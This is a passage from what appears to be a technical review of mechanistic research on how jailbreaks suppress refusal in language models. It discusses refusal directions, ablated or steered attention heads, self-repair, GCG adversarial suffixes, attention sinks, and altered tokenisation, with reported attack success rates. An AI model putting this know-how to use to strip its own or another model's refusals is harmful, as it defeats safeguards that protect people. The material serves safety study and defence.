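The effect is very large for so few heads, and it depends on which 20 heads are disturbed. Results for random heads varied a lot, with a 95% confidence interval of ±11.6 points in Llama-2-7B, but stayed far below those for the suppressed heads.

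This intervention does more than remove a head, however. The vector $r_h$ is the refusal direction, or a version of it traced back through the layers, translated into the head's own coordinates: $r_h = W_O^\top r$. Subtracting $0.8\,r_h$ from the head's output changes what the head writes along $r$ by

$$-0.8\; r \cdot (W_O W_O^\top r) = -0.8\,\lVert W_O^\top r\rVert^2$$

This can never be positive, so the subtraction reduces the component along the target direction even if the head normally plays no part in refusal. If a head's output contributes 0.3 along $r$ and $r_h$ has a length of 1, removing the head changes its contribution to 0, while the subtraction changes it to −0.5.

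The experiment therefore partly tests the refusal direction itself, which Arditi and colleagues had already shown to have a strong effect. The weak results for random heads suggest that the choice of head matters too. But $r_h$ can vary in length between heads, so the random heads may have received smaller pushes. Two further controls would help: equally long pushes along the target direction in other heads of the same layers, and random vectors of the same length in the suppressed heads.

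Yin and colleagues chose the factor 0.8 because smaller values did little and larger ones made the replies unstable, not to match what a jailbreak does. Setting each head to its average output in successful jailbreaks would imitate a jailbreak more closely. The experiment shows that writing against refusal through a few heads can be enough to produce compliance. The researchers say that real jailbreaks may also work in other ways.

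They don't describe how they graded the replies, and a grader that only looks for refusal phrases would misjudge some of their published examples. In one, the user asked how to get around a screening tool, and the altered Llama-3-8B wrote a guide to using the tool instead. In another, Llama-2-7B opened with a refusal and then wrote what the user had asked for.

A smaller test on Llama-3-70B suggests that weakening refusal in larger models requires changing more heads. The researchers found only 40 successful pairs and tested the intervention on 50 requests. The unaltered model complied with about 6% of them. Changing 8 heads raised compliance to only about 7%, while changing 20 raised it to 76% and changing 40 raised it to 97%. Those 40 heads were 2.3% of the heads examined in the 70-billion-parameter model, close to the 1.9% that 8 heads represented in the 8-billion-parameter model.

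They also applied the same intervention to the heads that become more active, but during successful jailbreaks. Average activity in the middle layers fell by 14% in Llama-3-8B and 18% in Llama-2-7B. The jailbreaks had already reduced this activity by 28% and 44%, respectively, compared with the plain requests. So these heads support some of the remaining harm signal, but other components must support much of it.

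### Removing up to 20 heads

Srivastava and Panda (2026), in *Attention Is Where You Attack*, got a very different result by removing heads. They looked for the heads that gave the most attention to the system prompt while the model was replying, on the theory that these heads carry safety instructions into the reply. They set the outputs of the top 5, 10, 15 or 20 heads to zero and gave three models 50 harmful requests with no jailbreak text.

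| Model | Refusals before removal | Refusals lost with 20 heads removed |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 39 | 1 |
| Llama-3-8B | 49 | 1 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 50 | 0 |

Removing fewer heads gave the same counts, and removing 20 random heads eliminated no refusals. With only 39 refusals to start from, the true loss for Mistral-7B could be as high as about 13%, which is still far below the rates Yin and colleagues found.

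Redirecting attention had a larger effect than removing heads in two of the three models. Srivastava and Panda's explanation is that when a head is removed, other components still carry enough of the signal for the model to refuse. In their account, a head with redirected attention still produces output, and later layers use this misleading output as if it were normal.

This is plausible and matches the contrast between flattening and removal in Llama-2. But redirection can affect many heads besides the 20 that were removed and, through them, the MLPs, so its larger effect doesn't prove that those 20 were responsible. To show that, the researchers would need to redirect only the heads they had removed and hold the rest of the model's attention fixed.

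A head can also attend to the system prompt for reasons unrelated to safety. The system prompt comes at the start, where attention sinks are common, so a head may attend to it heavily while outputting very little. Llama-2 also refused nearly all of Zhou and colleagues' requests without any system prompt, so attending to one can't be essential to refusal in that model.

*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) reports a broader search that doesn't rely on a rule for choosing heads. Zeroing any one of the 336 heads in Qwen2.5-1.5B left its refusal rate unchanged. In Phi-3-medium (14 billion parameters), the researchers removed attention one layer at a time and tested 16 requests that the model had refused. Only removing the first layer's attention reduced refusal substantially, from 100% to 69%, and it also made the replies less coherent. These results make it unlikely that any single head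 is indispensable, but a few heads in different layers could still replace one another.

### Removals that do weaken refusal

Removing heads weakens refusal in some studies. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ranked heads by how much each wrote along the refusal direction at the last token. They removed the top-ranked heads for each of 50 harmful requests in four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The safety classifier Llama-Guard-3-8B rated many more replies harmful as they removed more heads. In one example, Llama-3-8B refused a request with all its heads intact but gave a detailed harmful answer with 50 removed.

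Fifty heads is about 5% of the total in most of these models, two and a half times as many as Srivastava and Panda removed. Huang and colleagues also chose heads separately for each request, which should make the removal more effective. With around 200 heads removed, the replies became very short or incoherent. Qwen-7B claimed not to understand the request in 4% of replies with 100 heads removed and 46% with 200. Some of the change when many heads are removed therefore reflects general damage to the model.

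Their ranking used the size of each head's contribution and ignored its sign, so it could also select heads that write against refusal. Such heads seem to exist. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) identified heads that suppress refusal in models that write out their reasoning before answering. Zeroing a small share of them reduced the rate of harmful output to below 10%. If a set of 20 heads contains ten that write +1 towards refusal and ten that write −1, removing all 20 has no net effect, even though each head matters. A rule that selects heads by their attention to the system prompt could also mix the two kinds.

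*When Thinking Backfires* (2025) tests a narrower set of heads. When the reasoning models it studies answer without reasoning, their prompts contain an empty section where the reasoning would normally go. The researchers removed heads that attended strongly to this section during harmful requests. A probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations, then detected less refusal than after they removed random heads. The most influential heads were in the lower layers.

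Refusal may also depend on fewer heads in some models than in others. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) found that most heads contributed little to its measures of refusal, and that a fairly small group contributed most. In a Gemma model, the contributions were smaller and seemed more spread out. Huang and colleagues found that randomly switching off heads during training made the model rely less on any small group of heads afterwards.

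### When other components compensate

Srivastava and Panda's explanation for their result relies on self-repair, in which other components change what they do when one is removed and partly make up for the loss. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) observed this in language models recalling facts, as they report in *The Hydra Effect*. When they disabled one attention layer, a later one often compensated, even though the models were trained without dropout. Dropout switches off parts of a network at random during training, which might be expected to teach it to cope with missing parts.

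*Copy Suppression* (2023) shows how this can happen in GPT-2 small. When the model has to pick the correct one of two names, three heads copy that name to the output, and two later heads normally respond to the copying by lowering the name's probability. When the researchers removed the three copying heads, the two later heads lowered the name's probability less, which accounted for 39% of the self-repair. Other heads acted as backups. They attend little to the name when the copying heads are working, but attend to it more and raise its probability when those heads are removed.

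*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found self-repair in models of different sizes and families, but it usually made up for only part of the loss. These studies measured next-word prediction on ordinary text, so they show only that self-repair could protect refusal.

Refusal could also survive a removal without any compensation, simply because the model had more signal than it needed. Suppose the refusal signal adds up to 5, the model refuses whenever it is above 2, and the removed heads supply 2:

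| | Signal from removed heads | Signal from everything else | Total | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before removal | 2 | 3 | 5 | Refuses |
| Removal, no self-repair | 0 | 3 | 3 | Refuses |
| Removal, partial self-repair | 0 | 4 | 4 | Refuses |

Researchers can't distinguish the last two rows using the replies alone. They would have to measure how much the remaining heads and MLPs write towards refusal before and after the removal. Srivastava and Panda didn't report this measurement, so their result fits spare signal and self-repair equally well.

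If the model has more refusal signal than it needs, a jailbreak must cancel the surplus or suppress many heads at once. If the model relies on self-repair, a jailbreak might succeed by keeping the usual heads active but changing their output, since the components that compensate may respond only when something is missing.

### Why the studies disagree

The studies differ in several ways at once:

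| Study | How it chose heads | What it did to them | How it judged replies | Effect on refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Effect on next-token probabilities or top-layer activations | Flattened attention or removed output | Refusal phrases | Large when flattened, usually smaller when removed |
| Yin and colleagues | Suppression in successful jailbreaks | Subtracted a refusal-related vector | Not described | Very large with 8 heads |
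| Huang and colleagues | Size of contribution along the refusal direction | Removed output | Trained classifier | Large with about 50 heads |
| Srivastava and Panda | Attention to the system prompt | Removed output | Refusal phrases | Almost none with 20 heads |

The choice of heads probably explains part of the conflict. In Llama-2-7B, Zhou and colleagues single out a head in layer 2, while the heads that Huang and colleagues found most consistently important are in layers 12 and 16. Yin and colleagues didn't look above layer 14, so they couldn't have found those in layer 16. In Llama-3-8B, nine of the top 20 heads that Srivastava and Panda removed were in layer 0, but these didn't include head 22, which Yin and colleagues give as an example of a suppressed head.

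How the researchers altered the heads seems at least as important. Removal eliminates only a head's contribution, whereas subtraction can make the head work against refusal, and flattening can make its output unusual. This would explain why eight heads were enough for Yin and colleagues while Huang and colleagues had to remove dozens.

The graders are a less likely explanation. Phrase counting can miss replies that apologise and then comply, so Srivastava and Panda may have overlooked a few lost refusals. But the same grader recorded many more losses when they redirected attention, so it could detect a large effect. An unsuitable grader could have inflated the figures of Yin and colleagues, but it would have had to mark down only the random-head replies to produce such a large gap between those and the other replies.

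An experiment on Llama-3-8B, which three of these studies used, could resolve most of this conflict. It would compare removing the eight suppressed heads with subtracting the refusal-related vector, using the same requests, chat template and grader. If removal alone ended most refusals, the results would conflict mainly because the studies chose different heads. If only subtraction did, the main reason would be the type of intervention, and recording the other components during removal would show whether self-repair had preserved the refusals. Making equally strong subtractions in other heads of the same layers would show how much the effect depends on these eight heads and how much on the refusal direction itself.

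Even then, the experiment would only show what can stop a model from refusing a plain request. To learn whether these heads matter in real jailbreaks, researchers would have to run a successful jailbreak and set the eight heads' outputs to their values for the plain request. If the model then refused, but restoring eight other heads made no difference, the jailbreak would depend on suppressing the original eight.

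## How attention affects the model's internal refusal signal

If a jailbreak works by changing attention, that change should weaken the model's internal refusal signal. Arditi and colleagues tested this with an adversarial suffix, using the refusal direction to measure the signal. The attention heads that normally contribute most to the signal attended to the suffix instead of the request, and the signal dropped sharply. This closely matches the prediction, but the result comes from one suffix in one small model.

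### How Arditi and colleagues tested the refusal direction

The refusal direction is the difference between the model's average activations on 128 harmful instructions and on 128 harmless ones. The researchers computed this difference at each layer for each chat template token after the request, so a model with 24 layers and five such tokens would give 120 candidates. They used another 32 instructions of each kind to choose among them.

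Subtracting the averages captures anything that differs between the two sets of instructions. If the harmful instructions were also longer, the result would partly reflect length. The case for the refusal direction therefore depends on what happens when researchers remove or add it.

To remove it, they subtracted the part of each residual stream vector $x$ that lies along the direction:

$$x' = x - \hat r\,(\hat r^\top x)$$

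Here $\hat r$ is the direction scaled to a length of 1. If it were (0, 1), removing it would turn the vector (3, 4) into (3, 0). Removing the direction at every layer and position made the 13 models refuse far fewer of 100 harmful requests and give many more unsafe answers.

The intervention barely changed the models' general abilities. Llama-3-70B's score fell from 79.9% to 79.8% on a broad knowledge test and from 91.2% to 90.8% on maths problems. So the models didn't stop refusing simply because the intervention had damaged them.

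The researchers then did the reverse, adding the direction at one layer while the models read 100 harmless instructions. The models began to refuse these too. Gemma-7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

These tests show that the direction strongly affects refusal in all five model families tested, but they don't show what it represents. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that it could represent something like "harm" or "danger", and the reply about yoga would also fit that reading.

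### What one suffix did to the direction

Arditi and colleagues ran the suffix experiment on Qwen-1.8B, the smallest of their models, using an adversarial suffix that worked on many requests. They took 128 harmful requests that the model normally refused and ran each one three times: alone, with the adversarial suffix, and with a new random suffix of the same length. They also ran 128 harmless instructions for comparison.

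The vector at the last template token pointed strongly along the refusal direction for harmful requests, both on their own and with a random suffix. With the adversarial suffix, its component along that direction fell so far that the vectors resembled those for harmless instructions.

The researchers next looked for the source of the fall. They measured how much each head writes along the refusal direction at the last token, $n$:

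$$\sum_{j \le n} a_{nj}\;\hat r\cdot(W_O W_V\, x_j)$$

The eight attention heads that contributed most to the refusal direction on harmful requests contributed much less when the adversarial suffix was added. Their attention also shifted from the request to the suffix, more than it did with a random suffix.

Unlike Hu and colleagues' median over all heads, this result shows that attention shifted in heads that normally support refusal.

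Some dilution in these heads is therefore very likely. A suffix can't change the request's value vectors, so when a head attends less to the request, the request should contribute less to the refusal signal. The exception would be a head that attends less to the request overall but more to its most harmful words.

It is unclear how much of the fall in the refusal signal is due to dilution. The sum also includes the suffix's tokens, which could add nothing to the signal or reduce it. Splitting each head's output into a part from the request and a part from the suffix would show which.

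The experiment also doesn't show that the change in these eight heads causes the model to comply. To test this, researchers could rerun the successful jailbreak but make the eight heads attend as they do with a random suffix. If the refusal signal recovered and the model refused, the shift in attention would be a cause of the jailbreak; otherwise, it might be a side effect.

Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis is narrow. They found that this suffix had a consistent effect across 128 requests, but their tests don't show whether other suffixes work in the same way.

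### Ten thousand suffixes per model

Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, tested the first half of this finding on a much larger scale. They made 10,000 GCG suffixes for each of four models, 100 for each of 100 harmful requests. They tried each suffix on the 99 requests it wasn't made for, which gave 990,000 results per model. A language model graded the replies and agreed with human judgements 98.65% of the time.

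Their main measure is the suffix push, which is how far a suffix lowers the refusal signal:

$$\Delta = \langle a_{\text{request}},\, r\rangle - \langle a_{\text{request+suffix}},\, r\rangle$$

Here $a$ is the residual stream vector at the end of the instruction, $r$ is the refusal direction, and the angle brackets denote how much of $a$ lies along $r$. They also recorded how strong the signal was before they added the suffix, and how far the suffix moved the vector in directions unrelated to $r$.

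They estimated how each measure relates to success when the other two are at their average. The table converts their results into changes in the odds of success, for an increase of one standard deviation in each measure:

| Measure | Qwen-2.5-3B | Vicuna-13B | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suffix push | × 21 | × 32 | × 37 | × 2.9 |
| Refusal signal without the suffix | × 0.28 | × 0.01 | × 0.25 | no clear effect |
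| Movement in other directions | × 1.3 | × 0.46 | × 0.76 | × 1.7 |

For a suffix that works on 20% of requests, multiplying the odds of success by 2.9 would raise its success rate to about 42%, and multiplying them by 37 would raise it to about 90%. In all four models, suffixes that pushed the model further from refusal succeeded more often. Movement in other directions had a smaller and inconsistent effect.

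The first two rows suggest that refusal depends on how much of the refusal signal is left. If a suffix lowers the signal by 3, a request that starts at 5 ends at 2 and one that starts at 3 ends at 0, so the model is more likely to refuse the first.

Suffixes worked only slightly better on requests similar in meaning to the one they were made for, and this similarity explained less than 5% of the variation in success. So most of a suffix's effect on refusal doesn't depend on the topic of the request.

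But a strong link between the push and jailbreak success doesn't prove that the push causes success. A model that is about to comply should have a weak refusal signal at the end of the prompt, however the jailbreak works. Ball and colleagues also reworded requests to change how strongly they activated the refusal direction. Rewordings with a stronger signal were harder to jailbreak, as expected, but the correlations were very weak, at −0.08 for Qwen and −0.18 for Llama-3.2.

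Their analysis shows that successful suffixes generally suppress the refusal direction, which Arditi and colleagues had seen with one suffix. It doesn't measure attention either, so it doesn't show that the suffixes do this by redirecting the attention heads that normally write to the refusal direction.

### Weakening and restoring the signal

*Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) tested whether adding any text, even harmless padding, is enough to hide the harm in a prompt. It added harmless tokens to the end of jailbreak prompts for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and used a detector that measures how strongly the last token's vector points along a harm direction. Fifty tokens lowered the detector's F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, by 1.3 points, and 200 tokens lowered it by 4.8 points, from a starting score of 86.3.

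GCG suffixes are usually much shorter than 200 tokens but strongly suppress the refusal direction. They must therefore attract far more attention per token than ordinary text, add something to the model's activations that works against refusal, or both. The comparison is imperfect because the detector measures harm rather than refusal, and the two signals can differ.

A jailbreak can also succeed without drawing much attention away from the request. *Beyond Suffixes* (2026) compared GCG tokens placed before and after the request in a Llama model. Tokens placed after the request received more of the reply's attention in the later layers. When the tokens came first, the request still received most of the attention in most layers, even though the jailbreaks worked.

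This result makes sense because text placed before a request can change the request's own vectors, so the reply can attend closely to the request and still get a weaker harm signal from it. The result is therefore evidence against dilution explaining all jailbreaks, but not against it explaining suffixes. The researchers suggest studying attention together with refusal directions, which would allow a fairer comparison between the two positions.

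Other researchers have tried to undo jailbreaks by restoring the refusal signal. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) describes a system that adds a refusal direction at the attention step whenever a detector flags a prompt. On 100 harmful requests with GCG suffixes, the system reduced the attack success rate against Mistral-7B from 41.0% to 18.0%. The model refused 11.0% of harmless requests both with and without the system.

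This fits the idea that the suffixes work by suppressing refusal. But adding the refusal direction can make a model refuse even a question about yoga, so it would probably restore many refusals no matter what had removed them. A better test of the cause would be to add back only as much of the signal as the suffix removed.

### When suffix tokens become attention sinks

Attention sinks are tokens that receive a very large share of attention regardless of their meaning. They offer a more specific explanation of how a suffix might suppress the refusal signal. Gu, Pang and colleagues found sinks in language models of all sizes and with many kinds of input.

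The usual explanation is that attention weights must sum to 1, so a head must attend to something even when no token is useful, and the first few tokens are a convenient place. MIT HAN Lab's *How Attention Sinks Keep Language Models Stable* reports that models began to produce gibberish in long conversations when they dropped old tokens, including the first few, to save memory. When the models always kept the first four tokens, they could process more than 4 million.

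A normal sink does little harm because it tends to write very little, like the separator marks that Kobayashi and colleagues studied in BERT. If a suffix token becomes a sink and also has a value that works against refusal, the result can be quite different. Here is an invented example of a head that mostly attends to the first token:

| Source | Value along the refusal direction | Weight without suffix | Contribution | Weight with suffix | Contribution |
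|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First token | 0 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.54 | 0 |
| Request | +2 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Suffix | −0.5 | none | none | 0.40 | −0.20 |
| Total | | | 0.20 | | −0.08 |

The request loses only 0.04 of the head's attention, because most of the attention the suffix gains comes from the first token. Dilution lowers the head's output by 0.08, and injection lowers it by 0.20. A suffix could therefore make a head's output oppose refusal mainly by drawing on attention that had little effect while it was on the first token.

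*LLM Jailbreaks Exploit Attention Sinks*, a paper at the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, reports that suffix tokens tend to become sinks. Strengthening the influence of these sinks raised attack success by up to 276%, and weakening it cut success by up to 84%. The paper also reports that the sinks lower the refusal signal by writing along the refusal direction, and that these reductions build up from layer to layer.

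The percentages are relative changes. An 84% cut would lower a 50% success rate to 8%. A 276% increase is possible only for an attack that originally worked on less than about 27% of requests. Both figures are maximums and may come from different models or attacks. The paper's abstract reports that the results hold across several models and suffix methods, but it doesn't name them or give the original success rates, so it is hard to know how large the effect usually is.

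Even so, this is better evidence of a cause than a correlation would be, because the success rate changed when the researchers changed the sinks. The account of what the sinks write also supports the injection claim. Many small contributions could add up, since a reduction of 0.1 in each of 24 layers would lower the signal by 2.4.

What the intervention shows depends on how it weakened the sinks. Reducing the attention they receive would return some attention to the request, which would undo dilution as well as injection. Keeping the attention weights but shrinking what the sinks write would isolate the injection. Weakening an ordinary sink, such as the first token, by the same amount would be a useful control. If that also made the jailbreaks fail, the original result might be due to general disruption.

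The finding also needs to fit with the dominance scores that Ben-Tov and colleagues measured. A sink that contributes almost nothing would score low. GCG suffixes score unusually high, so if their tokens are sinks, they are not the usual harmless kind.

Researchers have also linked sinks to other failures. Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, in *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*, connect them to a fault in which a model asked to repeat one word starts producing unrelated text. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) covers several kinds of attack that exploit sinks, including hidden triggers planted during training. These cases make it more plausible that sinks are a general weak point, but their mechanisms differ from that of a suffix that suppresses refusal.

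A model built to avoid sinks would provide a stronger test. One way to build one is to add an extra term to the softmax denominator, so that the weights on real tokens can sum to less than 1 and a head can attend to almost nothing. MIT HAN Lab notes that OpenAI has adopted a sink mechanism in some of its models. If suffixes worked equally well on models with and without sinks, sinks would be one way to jailbreak a model but not a requirement.

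To compare ordinary and sink-free models fairly, researchers would have to run a new suffix search on each. Suffixes rarely transfer between models, so those made for an ordinary model might fail on a sink-free one for that reason alone. The models should also have the same safety training. The abstract of the sink study doesn't mention such a test.

### More than one refusal direction

The measurements above that use a single refusal direction could miss part of the signal. Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) used optimisation to find a subspace (a set of directions and all their combinations) that affects refusal. Kumar and Ahuja (2026), in *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models*, describe this subspace as better suited to controlling refusal than a single direction. Other work on suffixes suggests that refusal depends on many layers and positions.

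Having more than one refusal signal is compatible with the attention explanation, because it concerns what heads write rather than where they read from. But it affects how to interpret the experiments. Suppose a model refuses if either of two signals is above 1, and a request starts with both at 3. If a suffix reduces only the first signal to zero, the model will still refuse, but the suffix would appear to have eliminated refusal if researchers measured only the first signal.

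It could also help explain Ball and colleagues' mixed results for movement in other directions. Some of that movement may lie along refusal directions they didn't measure, which a suffix might weaken in one model and strengthen in another.

The obvious next test of the attention explanation is to repeat Arditi and colleagues' head analysis for each refusal direction. If suffixes drew attention away from the request in the heads that write each one, the explanation would be more convincing. If this happened in only one direction's heads, researchers would need to explain why the other heads didn't keep the model refusing.

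### Recognising harm without refusing

A model can apparently recognise that a request is harmful and still comply. Zhao and colleagues used the same method of subtracting averages to find a harmfulness direction at the last token of the instruction. It was almost unrelated to the refusal direction at the last template token. In Llama-2-7B, the two had a cosine similarity of about 0.1, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means directions at right angles.

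Adding either direction could make models refuse harmless instructions. In Llama-3-8B, the harmfulness direction caused refusals up to 94% of the time and the refusal direction up to 100%, though the harmfulness direction had a much weaker effect in the other two models. To separate the two directions, the researchers asked the models whether each instruction could cause harm, with "Certainly" meaning yes and "No" meaning no.

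For harmless instructions, the correct answer was "No". Adding the harmfulness direction made Qwen2-7B switch to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally didn't change the answer. This is good evidence that the two directions do different things, but weaker evidence that the refusal direction leaves the model's judgement of harm unchanged, because adding it might make "No" more likely whatever the judgement is.

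Zhao and colleagues then found that successful GCG suffixes generally weakened the refusal signal but often left the harmfulness signal high. A detector based on the harmfulness signal still classified the request as harmful in 91% to 100% of these jailbreaks, depending on the model, but in only 42% to 75% of successful jailbreaks that reworded the request persuasively.

How surprising the suffix result is depends on which token counts as the last one in the instruction. If it is the last token of the original request, the suffix can't change the signal there because of causal masking. The result is much more informative if the token is the last one in the suffix, because the suffix's own vectors then still contain information about harm.

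Arditi and colleagues found that a suffix suppressed the refusal direction, but they cite another study in which suffixes barely affected a model's representation of harmfulness. Both findings can be true if harmfulness and refusal are separate signals.

The separation between the harmfulness and refusal signals complements the attention explanation. The harmfulness signal forms at one position and the refusal signal at a later one, and only attention can carry information between them. A suffix might keep the harmfulness signal from reaching the later position (dilution) or cancel the refusal signal there (injection). The harmfulness signal might also arrive intact but fail to trigger refusal because an MLP no longer responds to it as usual. That would support the claim that attention carries the signal, but wouldn't require attention to the request to fall.

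Researchers could distinguish these cases by measuring both signals at each template token, layer by layer. If the harmfulness signal never reached the template, the failure would be in carrying it there. If it reached the template at full strength and the model still didn't refuse, the problem would be in how the model turns recognition of harm into a refusal.

### Suffixes that impose a response style

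Suffixes that people can't read may still carry information that affects the model's replies. In *Unleashing the Unseen*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) found that some adversarial suffixes give replies a consistent style, even when added to harmless requests. One made the model repeat itself, and another made it answer in the form of a simple computer program. Not every suffix had an effect the researchers could recognise.

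They also made suffixes from harmless examples of a particular style. Llama-2-7B complied with 67.8% of harmful requests when given a suffix for point-by-point answers, but with none when given one for poetry. With harmless requests, both suffixes produced their intended style about 87% of the time. So a suffix that strongly changes the style of a reply doesn't necessarily weaken refusal.

To see whether the request or the suffix had more influence, the researchers compared the model's final vectors for the request alone, the suffix alone and the two together. They give these correlations with the vector for the combined prompt:

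| Suffix | Correlation with the request alone | Correlation with the suffix alone |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated punctuation mark | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| GCG suffix | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| Poetry style | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Point-by-point style | 0.47 | 0.78 |

The suffixes that weakened refusal had more influence than the request, while the poetry suffix had less influence. But these vectors come from just before the model chooses its next word, so they largely reflect that choice. A harmful request alone leads to something like "I cannot". If the suffix alone and the combined prompt both lead to "Sure", their final vectors will be similar for that reason. The correlations may therefore reflect little more than the reply's change from refusal to agreement.

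Comparing vectors from middle layers would be more informative. It would also help to compare suffixes that lead to the same first word but differ in whether the model then complies.

This account fits with the injection claim. It suggests that a suffix adds a push towards a certain kind of reply to the residual stream, and that attention delivers this push. It is also consistent with Ball and colleagues' finding that the similarity between requests matters little, since a response style can apply to any topic. If a later MLP turned that style into compliance, attention would only carry the signal. This would need testing, because the poetry result shows that delivering a strong style signal isn't always enough.

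### Explaining jailbreaks one at a time

All these accounts concern what many jailbreaks have in common, whereas Kumar and Ahuja ask what made one particular jailbreak work. They compare a successful jailbreak with the plain request that the model refuses, and look for the fewest internal changes that restore the refusal.

The method uses a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a residual stream vector into many directions. Many of these correspond to recognisable concepts, such as violent requests or computer code. At each step, the method picks one token and one concept, and sets the concept's strength at that token to its value for the plain request. It then recalculates which change would help most and repeats.

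In Llama-3.1-8B, six to eight changes were enough on average. The larger Gemma-3-27B took about nine in the later layers. Two earlier methods, which chose all their changes at once and didn't distinguish between tokens, usually failed even after 20.

In the early layers of Llama, most of the useful changes were at tokens in the user's message. In the middle layers, they were mainly at punctuation and the chat template tokens. This matches the route through the template that Leong and colleagues found for ordinary refusals.

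In one case, the jailbreak prompt included a claim that the model was in a special developer mode. Two changes in a middle layer restored the refusal. One strengthened a concept linked to harmful requests at a template token, and the other weakened a concept linked to harmless coding questions at a punctuation mark. The jailbreak had apparently suppressed the first concept and activated the second.

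In an earlier layer of the same example, the last change needed to restore refusal strengthened a concept that seemed to represent harmless questions. It isn't obvious why this would restore refusal, and Kumar and Ahuja think they probably misread the concept. The labels on these directions are therefore less reliable than the finding that changing the directions affects the reply.

Kumar and Ahuja mostly judged success by whether the response's first word matched that of the original refusal. A model can begin with an apology and then comply, so some of their restored refusals may not have lasted. They also matched tokens between prompts of different lengths by repeating tokens in the shorter prompt or skipping tokens in the longer one. Other ways of matching them gave similar results.

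Their findings challenge the idea that one shift in attention explains every jailbreak, but attention could still play a part in each one. A change at a token in the user's message can affect the first word of the reply only if later tokens attend to that token. To test whether attention does more than carry these changes forward, researchers could apply the six or so changes to a GCG jailbreak and measure where the heads that normally write the refusal signal attend. If those heads attended to the request again, the suffix's ability to draw their attention away would depend on the altered concepts. If the model refused while the heads still attended to the suffix, refusal would not require their attention to return to the request.

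## Jailbreaks that do not use optimised suffixes

Hu and colleagues saw attention to the request fall with GCG, many-shot prompts and readable text found by search. All three add text to an unchanged request. Many other jailbreaks change how the request is spelled or worded, supply the start of the reply, or turn the request into a puzzle. Several of these leave no intact request that could lose attention to other text, so the dilution claim is hard to apply to them.

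### Altered spelling and tokenisation

A tokenizer normally splits text in one fixed way, though its vocabulary usually allows many others. Llama 3's tokenizer splits "penguin" into "p" and "enguin", but the tokens "peng" and "uin" spell the same word. In *Adversarial Tokenization*, Geh, Shao and Van den Broeck (2025) gave models harmful requests split in these alternative ways, without changing the text.

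They first checked whether models could still understand text in unusual tokens. They tried 15 multiple-choice questions on small models from the Llama 3, Gemma 2 and OLMo 2 families, with 128 random tokenisations at each distance from the usual one. Accuracy fell only gradually as the distance grew. They then ran a similar test with one harmful request, and the models tended to comply least when it was tokenised in the usual way. In Llama 3, compliance rose with distance and then fell, as it would if the model stopped refusing before it stopped understanding.

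In a larger test, the researchers searched for tokenisations that made compliance likely. Their grader scored each reply from 0 to 1 for how well it answered the harmful request. These are the average scores on AdvBench:

| Model | Usual tokens | Altered tokens | GCG suffix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 0.023 | 0.275 | 0.073 |
| Gemma 2 | 0.020 | 0.150 | 0.170 |
| OLMo 2 | 0.015 | 0.214 | 0.044 |

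Geh and colleagues explain this by the amount of text used in each stage of training. Pretraining uses so much that a model learns what many unusual tokenisations mean. Safety training uses far less, nearly all of it in the usual tokens, so the model may never learn to refuse the same request when it is tokenised differently.

A result with Llama Guard, a classifier that uses the same tokenizer as Llama 3, fits this explanation. When the researchers gave it the tokenisations they had found for Llama 3, the share of AdvBench requests it wrongly classified as safe rose from 3.3% to 16.2%. Llama Guard doesn't write refusals, and the search had never targeted it, so the weakness isn't confined to the way chat models begin their replies. A direct test of the explanation would be to add varied tokenisations to a model's safety training and check whether it refuses the requests again.

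Only someone who can feed tokens directly into a model can choose how a word is split into tokens, because a service that accepts plain text splits it itself. Anyone can misspell a word, though, and models seem to treat misspelled words and unusually split words alike. In *Broken Tokens?* (2025), models could correctly repeat a word given in unusual tokens, but did no better than chance at telling such a word from a real misspelling.

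Geh and colleagues don't measure attention, and no one appears to have published such a measurement for harmful requests with altered spelling or tokenisation. The simple form of dilution is an unlikely explanation, since these jailbreaks add no text to compete with the request. Splitting a word can even increase the request's share of attention. Take the head from the earlier worked example, where the exponentiated scores add up to 6 for the request and 2 for the template. Suppose that 4 of those 6 belong to one harmful word with a value of +3 along the refusal direction, and that everything else has a value of 0. Now split the word into three fragments, each with an exponentiated score of 2 and a value of only +0.5:

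| | Request's share of attention | Head's output along the refusal direction |
|---|---|---|
| Whole word | 6/8 = 0.75 | 4/8 × 3 = 1.5 |
| Three fragments | 8/10 = 0.80 | 6/10 × 0.5 = 0.3 |

The request gains attention, but the head writes only a fifth as much towards refusal, because the fragments don't carry the whole word's meaning. Measuring the attention rate alone would not show this failure.

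Attention may still be involved at an earlier step, because a model must use it to combine information from several positions to work out what a broken-up word means. The closest measurement comes from *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026), which added misspellings to school maths problems. Problems that the model got wrong as a result had more attention diverted to the corrupted tokens, but the model also used those tokens to reconstruct the intended words. In a regression on 4,160 examples, breaking words into more pieces was associated with more errors, even after controlling for the change in prompt length.

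Some individual cases suggest that refusal can return once a model has pieced the words together. *Breaking Safety at the Token Boundary* (2026) describes a request with broken-up words that one model called unclear. When allowed to reason first, the same model wrote the request out in ordinary words and then refused. Mistral-7B complied with another such request, but refused it when a system prompt told it to begin with an analysis. The training explanation predicts this, because the ordinary words were now in the text and later positions could attend to them. But an instruction to analyse a request might make a model more cautious about anything, so it needs testing on harmless requests with broken-up words.

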